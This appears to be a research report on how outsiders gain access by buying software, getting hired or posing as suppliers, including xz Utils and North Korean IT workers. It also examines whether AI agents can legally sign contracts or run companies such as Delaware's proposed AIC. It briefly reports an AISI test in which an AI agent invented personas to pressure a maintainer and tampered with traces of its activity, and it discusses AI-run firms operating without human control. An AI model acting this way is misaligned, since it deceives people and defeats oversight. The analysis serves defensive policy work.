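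The security firm Hudson Rock has since linked the attack to North Korea. Its account, published by Infostealers, relies on data from a computer infected with password-stealing software in August 2024. SecurityWeek reports that the data included passwords for Funnull's management portal and for the Cloudflare account that controlled polyfill.io. If the data is genuine, the computer's user could probably have operated the service, but the data does not establish who paid for it or why. The Treasury's statement does not mention North Korea.

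The problem continued after the suspension and the sanctions. Silent Push's *Post-Sanction Persistence* (2026) reports that the network behind Funnull now works through a changing set of front companies with clean records. In May 2026 the polyfill.io domain moved to a new registrar and became active again, and sites that still had the old link began showing visitors a login prompt. The registration hides the owner's name, and Trend Micro could not tell whether the owner was the same as in 2024.

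### Browser extensions

Browser extensions are small programs that add features to a web browser. Many have permission to read and change every page the user opens, including webmail and online banking, and the browser normally updates them automatically. Whoever buys an extension takes over its permissions and can send updates to its existing users.

The best-known case is The Great Suspender, an extension for Google's Chrome browser that saved memory by pausing unused tabs. It had about two million users when its developer sold it to an undisclosed buyer in June 2020. That October, the new owner released a version that could load code from outside servers. Users who compared this version with the published source code warned others within weeks, but Google did not remove the extension until February 2021.

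A smaller case involved QuickLens, a Chrome extension for searching with images that had about 7,000 users. Its developer listed it for sale on ExtensionHub, a marketplace for extensions, in October 2025, two days after first publishing it. A new owner took control on 1 February 2026, and a malicious update followed 16 days later. The update weakened security protections on the pages users visited and showed fake update messages, in an attempt to steal passwords and cryptocurrency. The researcher John Tuckner traced the change of owner. ShotBird, a screenshot tool from the same developer with about 800 users, also became malicious after changing owners.

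The largest malicious browser-extension campaign disclosed in 2025 does not appear to have depended on buying extensions. That December, the security firm Koi described a group it called ShadyPanda, whose extensions had reached 4.3 million users of Chrome and Microsoft Edge. Some had been legitimate for years before turning malicious in 2024. According to Koi, the group had published useful extensions itself and waited, which gives an attacker the same access as a purchase without a sale that others might notice.

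### Control without a sale

Programmer Dominic Tarr wrote event-stream, an npm package with roughly two million downloads a week. In 2018, when he no longer used it, he gave publishing rights to a stranger who had emailed him offering to maintain it. In September the stranger made event-stream depend on a second, little-known package, and in early October that package gained code to steal bitcoin from users of the Copay digital wallet.

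The theft code stayed inactive outside Copay, so most developers who installed it saw no harm. Developers discovered it on 20 November only because it used an outdated encryption function, which made some of their tools print a warning that they investigated. npm had let Tarr hand over the package without telling the people who relied on it. A review of the new dependency before Copay adopted it could have exposed the code.

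Widget Logic, a WordPress plugin with over three million downloads, seems to belong here too, although early reports said it had been bought. It had not been updated for five years when someone registered a domain in its name in June 2024. That August, a new version of the plugin began loading a script from the domain on every page of the websites that used it. Anchor Hosting's *How I Caught a WordPress Plugin Supply Chain Attack* describes how Ginder's software, which checks customers' home pages daily for unfamiliar scripts, flagged the script on 25 March 2026. The script displayed football scores and was harmless at the time, but the domain's owner could have replaced it with one that copied credit card numbers.

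Ginder reported the plugin to WordPress.org, which closed it within 20 minutes. The new owner had released a corrected version, but its version number made it appear older than the one on affected sites, so their automatic updates ignored it. A user had already complained publicly, in *Plugin is injecting unwanted scripts / malicious code*, that the plugin appeared to have changed hands. Ginder first wrote that someone had bought Widget Logic, but later told Melapress that an attacker had registered an expired domain and then obtained the right to publish updates. No evidence of a sale or a price has emerged.

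### Crypto AG

In the longest-running case, the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and its West German counterpart, the BND, secretly bought the Swiss company Crypto AG in June 1970 for about $5.75 million. Crypto AG made the machines that many governments used to encrypt their diplomatic and military messages. The Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF published the full story in February 2020, drawing on the agencies' internal histories.

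The new owners controlled the design of the machines, so they did not need remote access to the ones their customers used. American and German experts supplied encryption methods that looked strong but their own codebreakers could break, and the agencies intercepted the messages as they travelled by radio or cable. More than 120 countries bought equipment from Crypto AG, including Iran, Argentina, India and Pakistan. Some friendly governments received secure versions.

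A law firm in Liechtenstein hid the ownership behind shell companies and *bearer shares*, which belong to whoever holds the paper certificates, so the owner's name doesn't have to appear in any register. A few senior managers knew who the owners were, but nearly everyone else, including the salespeople who vouched for the machines, did not. The company also kept its name, its Swiss address and much of its staff, so customers had little reason to suspect anything had changed.

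Switzerland's neutrality made Crypto AG seem a safer choice than an American or Soviet supplier. The machines also encrypted and decrypted messages correctly, and few governments had mathematicians who could find the weakness. When customers became suspicious, the company had experts to reassure them. After the Falklands War of 1982, Argentine officials suspected that their enemies had read their messages. Argentina kept buying from the company after a Crypto AG mathematician, who was secretly working with the agencies, told the officials that an older device was probably to blame and that the main machines were unbreakable.

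Suspicion grew after Iran arrested Hans Bühler, one of the company's salesmen, in 1992 and held him for nine months. Bühler had not known about the arrangement, but he began asking questions after his release. The BND sold its share soon afterwards, and in 1995 the Baltimore Sun published a detailed investigation. The company denied the allegations and kept many of its customers. The CIA continued to own the company until 2018.

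Independent testing of the encryption would have been the best defence, and several of Crypto AG's own engineers did notice weaknesses. The Soviet Union and China avoided the problem by never buying from the company, because they distrusted its Western ties. Checking for a change of owner would have helped less than in the other cases, because the purchase secured an arrangement that already existed. The company had cooperated with American intelligence since the 1950s, and by 1967 it was selling a machine designed by the US National Security Agency.

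### How the cases compare

| Case | Price | Change of control to misuse | Misuse to discovery | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto AG, 1970 | About $5.75 million | Misuse came first | Decades | Former staff and journalists |
| Display Widgets, 2017 | $15,000 | 6 weeks | 3 weeks | A user |
| event-stream, 2018 | None | About 1 month | 6 to 7 weeks | Developers checking a warning |
| The Great Suspender, 2020 | Undisclosed | About 4 months | Weeks | Users who read the code |
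| polyfill.io, 2024 | Undisclosed | 4 months or less | Uncertain, public by June | Security firms |
| Widget Logic, 2024 | No known sale | About 2 months | Up to 19 months | A user, then a web host |
| Essential Plugin, 2025 | Six figures | About 3 months | 8 months | Uncertain |
| QuickLens, 2026 | Undisclosed | About 2 weeks | Within 2 weeks | A security researcher |

For Essential Plugin and event-stream, "misuse" means the date the harmful code was released. If it meant the date of the first visible harm, Essential Plugin's figure would fall from eight months to about two days.

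The known prices had little to do with how many machines the buyer could reach. Display Widgets sold for $15,000 and was on 200,000 sites, while event-stream changed hands for free and had far more users. Sellers seem to set prices by what a product earns, and a free plugin may earn very little while still running on many websites.

Most of the private buyers acted within four months, probably because a spammer earns nothing until the plugin shows spam. Waiting can help an attacker, because later checks may focus on recent changes, but it also gives people more time to find the code. Nobody publicly reported Essential Plugin's backdoor during the eight months it lay unused.

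How long the misuse went undiscovered depended heavily on whether outsiders could see its effects. Spam appears in search results and redirects annoy visitors, so somebody eventually complains. Users of Crypto AG's machines saw no such signs. Quiet data copying by a buyer would probably take longer to discover than spam or redirects, but less time than the misuse of Crypto AG's machines, because copying leaves traces in network records but does not change what people see on the screen.

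No seller, marketplace or government agency stopped the misuse before it began in any of these cases. Users and security specialists detected most of it, usually after the harmful code was already running. The polyfill.io case is a partial exception because people objected to the new owner months in advance, but their warning helped only the websites whose owners acted on it.

### Cases that nobody has found

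This list leaves out every hostile purchase that remains secret, so it cannot show how common such purchases are. It also probably makes them look clumsier and shorter-lived than they are. A purchase made in 2025 and discovered ten years later cannot appear on any list until 2035, while a buyer who sent out spam within a month is already on this one. An average time to discovery calculated from recent cases is therefore too low.

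ThaiCERT's *Backdoor Discovered in Quick Page/Post Redirect Plugin* (2026) reports that another WordPress plugin, used on more than 70,000 websites, had contained a backdoor since 2020. Ginder found it in 2026 because 12 of the sites he managed had copies that differed from the official version. There is no sign that the plugin was sold, but a backdoor planted by a buyer could have gone unnoticed for just as long. Ginder told Melapress that past attacks probably remain undiscovered, since nobody has closely examined most plugin code.

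Counting plugins can also exaggerate the problem. Two buyers account for about 40 of the plugins mentioned here, so those plugins represent only two decisions to attack. Widget Logic was briefly recorded as a purchase but probably was not one.

Most people who buy a supplier want to run it or resell it. The WordPress plugin directory holds more than 60,000 plugins, according to The Next Web, and many belong to individuals or small teams who may eventually sell. Nobody publishes a count of those sales, so the share that turn out to be hostile is unknown, though it is probably small. That rarity makes hostile purchases hard to pick out. Essential Plugin, for example, looked like any other declining business with a new owner until August 2025.

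## Has anyone got in by being hired, or by posing as a supplier?

In publicly known cases, far more people have gained access to companies' systems by getting hired than by buying a supplier. The largest group are North Koreans who do remote IT work under false names. Other people have earned trust by volunteering for an open-source project, or have impersonated a supplier or colleague the victim already knew.

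### North Korean IT workers

Thousands of North Korean computer specialists, many of them working from China or Russia, take remote jobs with foreign companies. Sanctions generally forbid American companies to pay them, so they apply under other people's names. The Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses* (March 2026) puts the income from these schemes at nearly $800 million in 2024. North Korea's government receives an estimated 85 to 90% of the revenue, according to the FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026).

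The workers depend on paid helpers inside the United States. In 2022 and 2023, several companies hired someone using the stolen identity of a real American, "Andrew M.", and sent laptops to Matthew Knoot's home in Nashville, Tennessee. Knoot installed remote-control software on the laptops so that a North Korean in China could do the work while the employers saw logins from Nashville. When the Justice Department announced Knoot's 18-month prison sentence in May 2026, it said most or all of the wages had been reported to the tax authorities as Andrew M.'s income.

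Justice Department announcements and, for the fee in the Arizona case, Fortune (2025) give these figures for five schemes in which courts have convicted American helpers:

| Helpers | US companies | Earned from employers | Known pay of US helpers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christina Chapman, Arizona | 309 | Over $17 million | $176,850 |
| Kejia Wang, Zhenxing Wang and four others | Over 100 | Over $5 million | Nearly $700,000 |
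| Three men prosecuted in Georgia | Not stated | About $1.28 million | At least $59,000 |
| Erick Prince, New York | Over 64 | Over $943,000 | $89,000 |
| Matthew Knoot, Tennessee | At least 4 | Over $250,000 | $15,100 |

The helpers' known pay was only about 1% to 14% of what the schemes earned. The prosecutions cover a small part of the business. The five schemes earned about $24 million over several years, which is 3% of the Treasury's estimate for 2024 alone.

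Most of these workers seem to have wanted wages, but their jobs also gave them access to sensitive data. In early 2024, a member of the Wangs' scheme took files from a Californian defence contractor that builds equipment using AI, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* (April 2026). Some of the files contained export-controlled military technical data. The FBI says that even workers who don't deliberately steal data tend to leak it, because most of them have to record their screens to show their managers what they did that day. In *US Government Hired a North Korean IT Worker, FBI Investigating*, Alger (2026) reported in August that a federal agency, which she did not name, had hired one of these workers.

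In most of these cases, the identity check failed. A background check on Andrew M. confirms that he exists and has no criminal record, but not that he is the person applying. Employers have responded with live interviews and physical tests, and the North Koreans have hired other people to take them. The Justice Department said in November 2025 that two of the men prosecuted in Georgia, one of them a serving soldier, had taken drug tests on the workers' behalf. By October 2026, the FBI had seen paid Americans appear on camera, attend meetings and submit fingerprints.

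### How the workers were caught

The Justice Department rarely explains how an investigation began, but several schemes ended when the FBI searched a helper's home. The FBI found more than 90 laptops at Chapman's house in October 2023. A year later, searches of eight locations connected with the Wangs' scheme turned up more than 70 laptops and remote-access devices. In September 2026, agents went to more than 40 suspected laptop farms in Texas. The Justice Department (2026) reported the seizure of about 187 devices in the wider operation.

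Helpers are the weak point because they live where American police can arrest them. The Wangs went to prison, but eight other people charged in their case were still at large at the time. Finding a large laptop farm also exposes many false employees at once, and the FBI says the North Koreans now spread their laptops over more and smaller farms.

Such an arrangement can last for years. *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms responsible for $3 million* (Greig, 2026) describes charges against two Americans who allegedly hosted laptops from 2019 to 2026. Prosecutors say the scheme took in more than $3 million from about 70 companies in 17 states, including healthcare and cyber security firms.

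Employers have caught some workers themselves. In July 2024, the security training company KnowBe4 hired a software engineer after four video interviews and a background check. The engineer's new laptop began loading malicious software almost as soon as it arrived. This set off an alarm in KnowBe4's security tools, and staff cut the laptop off within half an hour. Someone who had quietly done the job would not have set off that alarm.

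The FBI currently says that no single sign identifies these workers. It recommends checking identity throughout employment, limiting what each employee can access, and having the personnel, security and IT departments compare what they know. It also warns that aggressive screening would reject many honest remote workers.

### Front companies

Some of the North Koreans' helpers offered workers through a company. Prince's firm, Taggcar, contracted to supply "certified" IT workers to American businesses, though Prince knew the workers were abroad and using false identities. Of these cases, this one comes closest to being hired as a supplier. A customer that looked into Taggcar would have found a real company with an American owner, so it also needed to check the workers.

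The Wangs' companies, Hopana Tech, Tony WKJ and Independent Lab, had no employees or operations, but their bank accounts received millions of dollars from American employers. SentinelOne's *DPRK IT Workers* found that four such front companies, including Independent Lab, had copied their websites from genuine technology firms. A customer could have asked for client references and contacted those clients independently.

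North Korean hackers have also set up companies that posed as employers. In April 2025, Reuters reported on two firms that researchers at Silent Push had tied to the Lazarus Group, a hacking organisation within North Korean intelligence. BlockNovas was registered in New Mexico and Softglide in New York. In fake job interviews, the hackers got software developers to install malware that could steal cryptocurrency and passwords. A stolen password might then give the hackers access to the systems of a developer's real employer. Silent Push's *Contagious Interview* adds that the hackers used AI to generate profiles of employees who did not exist.

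Registration put the two firms in an official register, where a cautious applicant could look them up. A registered company can also make contracts and apply for a bank account, although these hackers may have wanted little more than to look like a business.

Registration did not prove that anyone worked at the companies or show who was in charge. Reuters could not find the people named in the documents. BlockNovas's address in South Carolina appeared to be an empty lot, and a small tax office in Buffalo seems to have registered Softglide. New Mexico's secretary of state said that the BlockNovas filing complied with the law and the office could not have known of a link to North Korea. Stricter incorporation checks might have helped, but the South Carolina address already looked suspicious on an online map. The FBI seized BlockNovas's website that month, after Silent Push had confirmed several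 victims.

### xz Utils

The attacker in the xz Utils case got in by doing good work for free. xz Utils is a set of file-compression tools included in most versions of Linux, and for years one volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it. In late 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending small fixes. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Cox, 2024) describes more than two years of diligent, effective contributions from Jia Tan. Nobody has publicly established who was behind the name, or whether it was one person.

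In the summer of 2022, two other identities, "Dennis Ens" and "Jigar Kumar", complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to bring in a new maintainer. On its research site Securelist, the security company Kaspersky treats them as part of the same operation. Collin had told the project's mailing list about long-term health problems and had little help, so handing some of the work to a capable volunteer was sensible.

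By March 2023 Jia Tan was publishing xz releases. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) counts more than 500 patches by Jia Tan across several projects. It also notes that in July 2023 Jia Tan turned off some of an outside testing service's checks on xz, which made the later attack harder to detect.

Jia Tan put the backdoor in version 5.6.0, in February 2024, hidden in files that looked like test data. *Beneath the Mask* (2025) explains that many Linux systems load xz's code into sshd, the program that handles remote logins. On those systems, the backdoor would have let whoever held a secret key run commands without a password.

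The backdoor had reached mainly test versions of Linux when Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to xz and published a warning on 29 March 2024, five weeks after the release. If the backdoor had run a little faster, it might have spread to a large share of the world's servers.

No one else on the project checked what Jia Tan released. Part of the backdoor was in the packaged release but not in the public source code, so comparing the two would have revealed a difference. Developers have since built tools that make this easier. *Beneath the Mask* mentions one, backseat-signed, which helps verify that a Linux package came from its published source.

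### Why good work proves so little

A useful patch is evidence of skill, but a patient attacker can send the same patch as an honest volunteer. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this precise:

odds of hostility after seeing the work = odds before × P(work | hostile) / P(work | honest)

Here P(work | hostile) is the probability that a hostile contributor would produce this work, and P(work | honest) is the probability that an honest one would. If the two are equal, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. Suppose one in 10,000 regular contributors is hostile. After a contributor sends 500 good patches that hostile and honest contributors are equally likely to send, the chance that this contributor is hostile is still one in 10,000.

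A record of good work helps rule out impatient attackers, such as the buyers who put spam into WordPress plugins within weeks of acquiring them. But it does almost nothing to rule out someone willing to wait two years, and a project that rewards long service with more access will eventually give that person the access they wanted.

Behaviour that an honest contributor would be unlikely to show could distinguish an attacker from one. Switching off a test is a possible example, but honest developers also do this when a test gives false alarms. Some cases remain unclear even after an attack is discovered. *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) discusses a feature from a little-known developer whose account dates from after 2021 and who contributed nothing once the xz attack was public. The paper concludes that the feature could have been a genuine contribution, part of the attack, or both. Most of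 Jia Tan's legitimate-seeming work is still in xz, according to *Beneath the Mask*.

A maintainer therefore learns more by examining each release than by judging its author's character. But volunteers have little time to examine releases, and Jia Tan was the person who had offered to help.

### Invoices in a supplier's name

Criminals who pose as suppliers usually want money. In *business email compromise* (BEC), they take over or imitate a business email account and ask for a payment. Commonly, they write to a customer in a supplier's name and say that the supplier's bank details have changed. The customer then pays a real invoice into an account the criminals control.

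Reported losses from business email compromise (BEC) came to $3.046 billion in 2025, according to SecureWorld's *FBI*. The FBI ranks BEC second among online crimes by losses, behind investment fraud at $8.6 billion. The BEC total excludes unreported losses and combines supplier fraud with other kinds, such as fake orders from someone posing as a company's chief executive.

In the best-known case of posing as a supplier, Evaldas Rimasauskas, a Lithuanian, and his accomplices took more than $120 million from Google and Facebook between 2013 and 2015. Rimasauskas registered a company in Latvia with the same name as Quanta Computer, a Taiwanese manufacturer that supplied both firms, and opened bank accounts for it in Latvia and Cyprus. Accomplices then used emails and forged invoices to direct payments for genuine goods to those accounts. The names on the invoices and bank accounts matched the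 real supplier's. Calling Quanta to check the new account details would probably have ended the scheme.

Rimasauskas gained no access to the two firms' computers, but his case shows that large, technically able companies can mistake a stranger for an established supplier. The attacks on outsourced help desks show that a similar deception can get an attacker a password instead of a payment.

### What AI has changed

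A video call is no longer a reliable way to check that a message is real. In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the chief financial officer in Britain. The employee suspected a scam but was reassured by a video call with fake versions of the finance chief and several colleagues. The employee made 15 transfers, totalling about $25 million, to five bank accounts in Hong Kong, and discovered the fraud only after contacting head office.

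Hong Kong police believed the criminals had prepared the video in advance from public recordings and added AI-made voices. There was little real conversation, so an unexpected question might have exposed the fakes. Calling the finance chief back on a known number would have been a more reliable check. Arup said its systems were not compromised.

The FBI's annual figures suggest that AI was involved in a small share of reported fraud in 2025. Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026) reports that the FBI linked AI to more than 22,000 complaints and nearly $893 million in losses, less than 5% of all reported losses. AI-linked losses from business email compromise (BEC) were just over $30 million, about 1% of all BEC losses.

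These are minimum figures, because victims can only report AI use they recognise, and a well-written email carries no sign of who or what wrote it. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that the FBI also thinks the true numbers may be higher. Still, $3 billion in BEC losses is only slightly above the $2.9 billion the FBI recorded for 2023, so AI does not seem to have caused a sudden jump in this type of fraud.

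In late 2024, Fred Heiding and colleagues sent personalised phishing emails to 101 volunteers. About 54% of those who received emails written entirely by AI clicked the link, the same share as for emails by human experts. Only 12% clicked the link in a generic scam email. The groups were small, and clicking a link is much less serious than handing over a password, but the AI took minutes to do work that took an expert much longer. In a 2025 study by Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid, listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real speaker about 80% of the time, and recognised an AI voice as artificial only about 60% of the time.

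AI has also weakened some old warning signs. The FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), a joint notice from several governments, still lists clumsy language in an applicant's profile as a reason for suspicion. However, it notes that North Koreans can use language models to write convincing profiles in languages they do not speak well.

Stolen recordings can be more useful to criminals than AI-made ones. In November 2026, the FBI's *North Korean Hackers Use Secretly Recorded Webcam Library of 900+ Tech Workers* described a scheme that had taken more than $400 million in cryptocurrency in 18 months. The hackers took over a victim's messaging account, invited the victim's contacts to a fake video meeting, and played real footage of the victim recorded earlier. They have begun to make deepfakes of well-known people in the industry,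 but the FBI says the scheme still relies overwhelmingly on genuine footage.

The same hackers have sought access as well as money. Earlier in 2026, they lured a maintainer of an important JavaScript library into one of these meetings, and the FBI says they came close to compromising the software that depends on the library. The invitation came through an account that looked trustworthy, and the maintainer recognized at least one face on the screen. Messaging that person through a different service might have revealed the deception, unless the hackers controlled that account too.

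### What needed a body, a bank account or an address

An AI agent has no body, bank account or home address unless somebody provides them. The schemes differed widely in how much they needed these things:

| Scheme | Human body | Bank account | Local address |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korean IT workers | Often, for interviews and physical tests | Usually, often in another person's name | Yes, to receive the laptop |
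| BlockNovas and Softglide | No known role after registration | None reported | On paper |
| xz Utils | No | No | No |
| False Quanta invoices | Yes, to set up the company and accounts | Yes | Yes, for the company |
| Arup | Only imitations on screen | Yes, five accounts | No |
| Fake video meetings | Recordings of real people | No, the hackers took cryptocurrency | No |

Most of these needs come from being paid and equipped rather than from using the access. An employer wants somewhere to send the laptop and the wages, and may want to see the employee's face. Once the laptop is connected, all of the work happens online.

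The North Koreans relied on paid helpers, who hosted laptops and lent their bank accounts for a share of the payments. The Treasury says one man probably let a North Korean procurement agent open accounts in his name. According to the FBI, some helpers do not know who they are working for. An AI agent that could hire people might try the same approach, and the pay in the American cases suggests it would not need much money. But its helpers could be found, searched and questioned, which is also the North Koreans' main weakness.

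The FBI says that North Korean workers increasingly get a job and then pay freelancers in countries such as Pakistan, India or Nigeria to do the work for a fraction of the salary. An agent that could write the code itself would not need these freelancers, though it would still need a person to take any drug test the employer required.

The xz attack is the most worrying precedent for AI agents because it required only an email address, an account on a code-hosting site, skill and patience. Jia Tan never had to show a passport or receive a payment. The agent in the AISI test of July 2026 applied similar pressure by inventing several people to push a maintainer into accepting its code, but unlike Jia Tan, it had not spent two years earning the maintainer's trust.

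## Can an AI agent legally own a company or sign a contract?

An AI agent cannot own a company or be a party to a contract, because current law does not recognise it as a legal person. But it can commit the person or company it acts for to a contract, even one that no human has read. Legal scholars disagree about whether an agent could control a company with no human in charge. Some think American law already allows this, while others think such a company would soon dissolve. Delaware officials have drafted a bill that would let AI agents manage companies under a human or corporate owner.

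### Contracts that nobody has read

Most American law on this point comes from the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute that every state except New York has adopted. It defines an *electronic agent* as a program that someone uses to start or answer a transaction without an individual reviewing each step. Two such programs can form a contract even if no individual knew what the programs were doing or saw the terms. Under the official comments, the program is a tool and its user is generally responsible for the results. The drafters foresaw that AI might one day let programs act autonomously, and left it to the courts to adapt.

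Suppose the owner of a dental practice asks an AI agent to find a company to look after the practice's computers for up to $2,000 a month. The agent compares several managed service providers (MSPs) and accepts one provider's standard terms online. The contract, which the owner never opens, costs $1,800 a month for three years and gives the MSP an administrator's password.

The practice probably owes the full $64,800. The owner set up the agent to make this kind of deal, so the agent's click counts as the practice's signature. Not having read a contract is rarely a defence, but the owner could still rely on the ordinary defences, for example if the MSP lied about its services.

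If the agent had agreed to $5,000 a month, the answer would depend more on what the MSP knew. A court that saw the agent as a tool would probably hold the practice to the deal, since the MSP had no way of knowing about the $2,000 limit. A court that applied the law of agency, which governs people who act for others, would ask whether the practice had made the agent appear to have authority. Giving the agent the practice's email account and payment card might be enough. If the agent had told the MSP about the limit, the practice would have a much better case.

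The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), which drafts commercial laws for countries to adopt, addressed such surprises in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting. The Model Law normally attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses it. But the other side cannot rely on an action if they knew or should have known that the user could not reasonably have expected it. A price of $5,000 a month might not alert the MSP, but $500,000 from a small dental practice should. The Model Law applies only in countries that have enacted it.

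Singapore's highest court dealt with a similar problem in 2020. After a fault at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine, a customer's trading program sold ether, a digital currency, at about 250 times the market price. Quoine cancelled the trades, and the court held that this broke its contract with the customer. Since a program has no beliefs, the judges asked what its programmer had known when writing it. This approach works for a program that always gives the same output for the same input, but the developer of an AI agent may have no idea what deals it will make.

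### Is the software an agent in the legal sense?

The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of the law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. Samir Chopra and Laurence White argued against this view in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011). They thought applying agency law to sophisticated software would divide the risks more fairly, because agency law does not automatically bind a principal to deals outside the agent's authority.

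The comparison with human agents has limits. A human agent who exceeds their authority may have to compensate the other party, but software has no money of its own. It is also unclear whether software can consent to act for someone, as the standard definition of agency requires. Werbach argues in *Agents, Inc* that tort, contract and agency law cannot close the resulting accountability gap by themselves, because someone must first be able to identify who is responsible and ensure there is money to pay.

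Courts are unlikely to let a business blame its software. Air Canada's website chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares, and in 2024 the airline told a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages. The case concerned misleading information, not whether a contract had been formed, but courts would probably be as sceptical of an owner who disowned an AI agent's purchase.

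If an AI agent has no principal, a hospital that hired it to run its servers would probably have no contract, because a contract needs at least two parties that the law recognises. The lack of a contract would help the hospital in court, but the hospital might already have given the agent a password, which would keep working until somebody cancelled it.

### A company with no members

An agent's contract is much safer for the other party if a company is legally responsible for it. The debate over whether software could solely control such a company centres on the limited liability company (LLC), a common American business form. An LLC is a legal person separate from its owners, or *members*, and a private contract called the operating agreement sets out how it makes decisions. Corporations face stricter rules; for example, the directors of a Delaware corporation must be human.

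Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, set out the argument in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) and later articles. It has four steps:

1. A person forms an LLC and is its only member.
2. The person adopts an operating agreement that commits the LLC to act as a particular piece of software directs.
3. The person transfers assets to the LLC, such as money and the computers that run the software.
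4. The person withdraws, leaving the LLC with no members.

If this works, the LLC can still own property and make contracts, but no human has the right to overrule the software. The software doesn't need to be a legal person, because the LLC is one.

The last step of Bayern's method is its weak point. Under the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, the model for many states' laws, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member and can then only settle its affairs and close. On this view, the method gives the software about three months before the LLC has to start closing.

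Bayern replies that an operating agreement can override most of the Act's rules, and that the 90-day limit is not on the Act's list of exceptions. Matthew Scherer, in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), doubts that the statutes support a company that permanently has no members. Legislatures wrote them for businesses with owners, and a judge could well interpret them that way. Bayern also suggests avoiding the limit by making two LLCs each other's members before the humans leave, so that each still has a member, though not a human one. No court seems to have ruled on either arrangement. Scherer's view seems more likely to prevail, since judges tend to resist readings that defeat a statute's evident purpose.

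A 90-day limit would still leave enough time to harm customers. The buyer of the QuickLens browser extension released a malicious update about two weeks after taking control. The state may also not notice that an LLC's last member has left, because members do not usually appear in the public register. The company's bank account and passwords could keep working after it had legally dissolved.

### Algorithmic entities

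Lynn LoPucki, an American law professor, took Bayern's argument as a warning. LoPucki's *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) argues that companies without human controllers would do best in crime and terrorism, because software doesn't fear prison as human criminals do. A company's identity would also let the software trade and build up wealth without revealing what it was.

LoPucki thought governments would struggle to prevent algorithms from controlling companies. In LoPucki's view, most countries' company laws would allow some form of algorithmic control, and American states in particular often do not know who controls the companies they register. A company can also move its registration elsewhere if one government becomes strict. Governments compete for registration fees, so each has a reason to stay lenient.

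No example of such a company has been confirmed, though LoPucki would reply that an outsider could not easily recognise one. The argument about crime is also weaker if criminals can get what they need from an ordinary front company, as the North Korean IT workers' helpers did.

Daniel Gervais and John Nay were more hopeful in *Artificial Intelligence and Interspecific Law* (*Science*, 2023). They considered how the law could accommodate companies run by AI, reasoning that a company can be regulated and sued. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*, say the earlier paper argued that several states have no clear legal bar to a company run entirely by AI. The lack of a clear bar doesn't show that the law permits such a company. A court would have to settle the question, and it could rule against the company because of the 90-day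 rule.

### Delaware's proposed Artificial Intelligence Company

More than two-thirds of the 500 largest American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its company law matters far beyond the state. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill dated 2 June, would create a new kind of company, the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC). An AI agent would manage the company and conduct its business "without routine human supervision or intervention".

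AICs would exist only within a 30-month trial, or "regulatory sandbox", and each applicant would have to finish its test within 24 months. A committee with ten voting members would decide who may take part. The Secretary of State would chair it, and the other voting members would be the Attorney General, the Chief Justice, the chair of the state's AI commission, two lawyers, two people with AI experience and two people the Secretary chooses. The committee would normally have 30 days to decide, and applicants could not appeal.

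Each AIC would have exactly one member, either a human or a Delaware company. The draft blocks both of Bayern's arrangements, because an AIC dissolves if it has no member and one AIC cannot be the member of another. The member can dissolve the company at any time. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that an AIC could sue "at the agent's direction", but under the draft only the member may sue in the AIC's name.

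The AI agent must document every action in a signed log, and the company must keep its records for at least two years after the test. State officials can ask to see them. But the agent would write the log itself, and the draft does not require anyone to check it against what happened. The agent could tamper with the log, as an agent in the AISI test did with traces of its earlier activity. An independent copy of the bank, email and server records would be harder to falsify.

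Before dealing with another business, an AIC must identify its member and disclose that it is part of a temporary trial and that Delaware does not endorse it. Its name must contain "AIC" or the full phrase the letters stand for. Its public certificate must name the member and state that an AI agent runs the company, which is more than an ordinary Delaware LLC has to reveal.

The draft also addresses the problem that troubled the Singapore court, because someone suing an AIC would not need to find out what a programmer was thinking. An AI agent is presumed to know any fact it holds or can work out, and to intend the consequences that a sensible person would foresee.

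### Capital and the liability shield

Someone who wins a case against an AIC would first look to the company's own money. If M is the minimum amount set by the Secretary of State, an AIC must meet two numerical tests:

total assets > total liabilities + M

cash and similar assets ≥ M

The draft gives no figure for M. If M were $100,000, an AIC with $400,000 in assets, $250,000 in liabilities and $120,000 in cash would pass both tests. An AIC must also have "sufficient capital" for its type of business and be able to pay its debts on time.

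Suppose this AIC manages a hospital's servers and its AI agent leaks patient records, causing $10 million of damage. The company can pay only a small fraction of that. The member is generally not liable if the AIC had adequate capital when the leak happened. The member loses this protection if they used the company to commit fraud or wilfully break the law, or let it do business they knew, or should have known, was outside its stated purpose. The hospital might also argue that $400,000 was never enough for a business holding patient records.

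Another clause seems to conflict with the shield because it requires the member to keep adding money "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized" and lets a creditor enforce this duty. Under a literal reading, the hospital could make the member top up the company after the leak, which might mean paying most of the loss. If legislators intend the shield to hold in a case like this, they need to limit the duty. Without a limit, the shield is much weaker than its supporters suggest.

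### Could an AIC buy a supplier?

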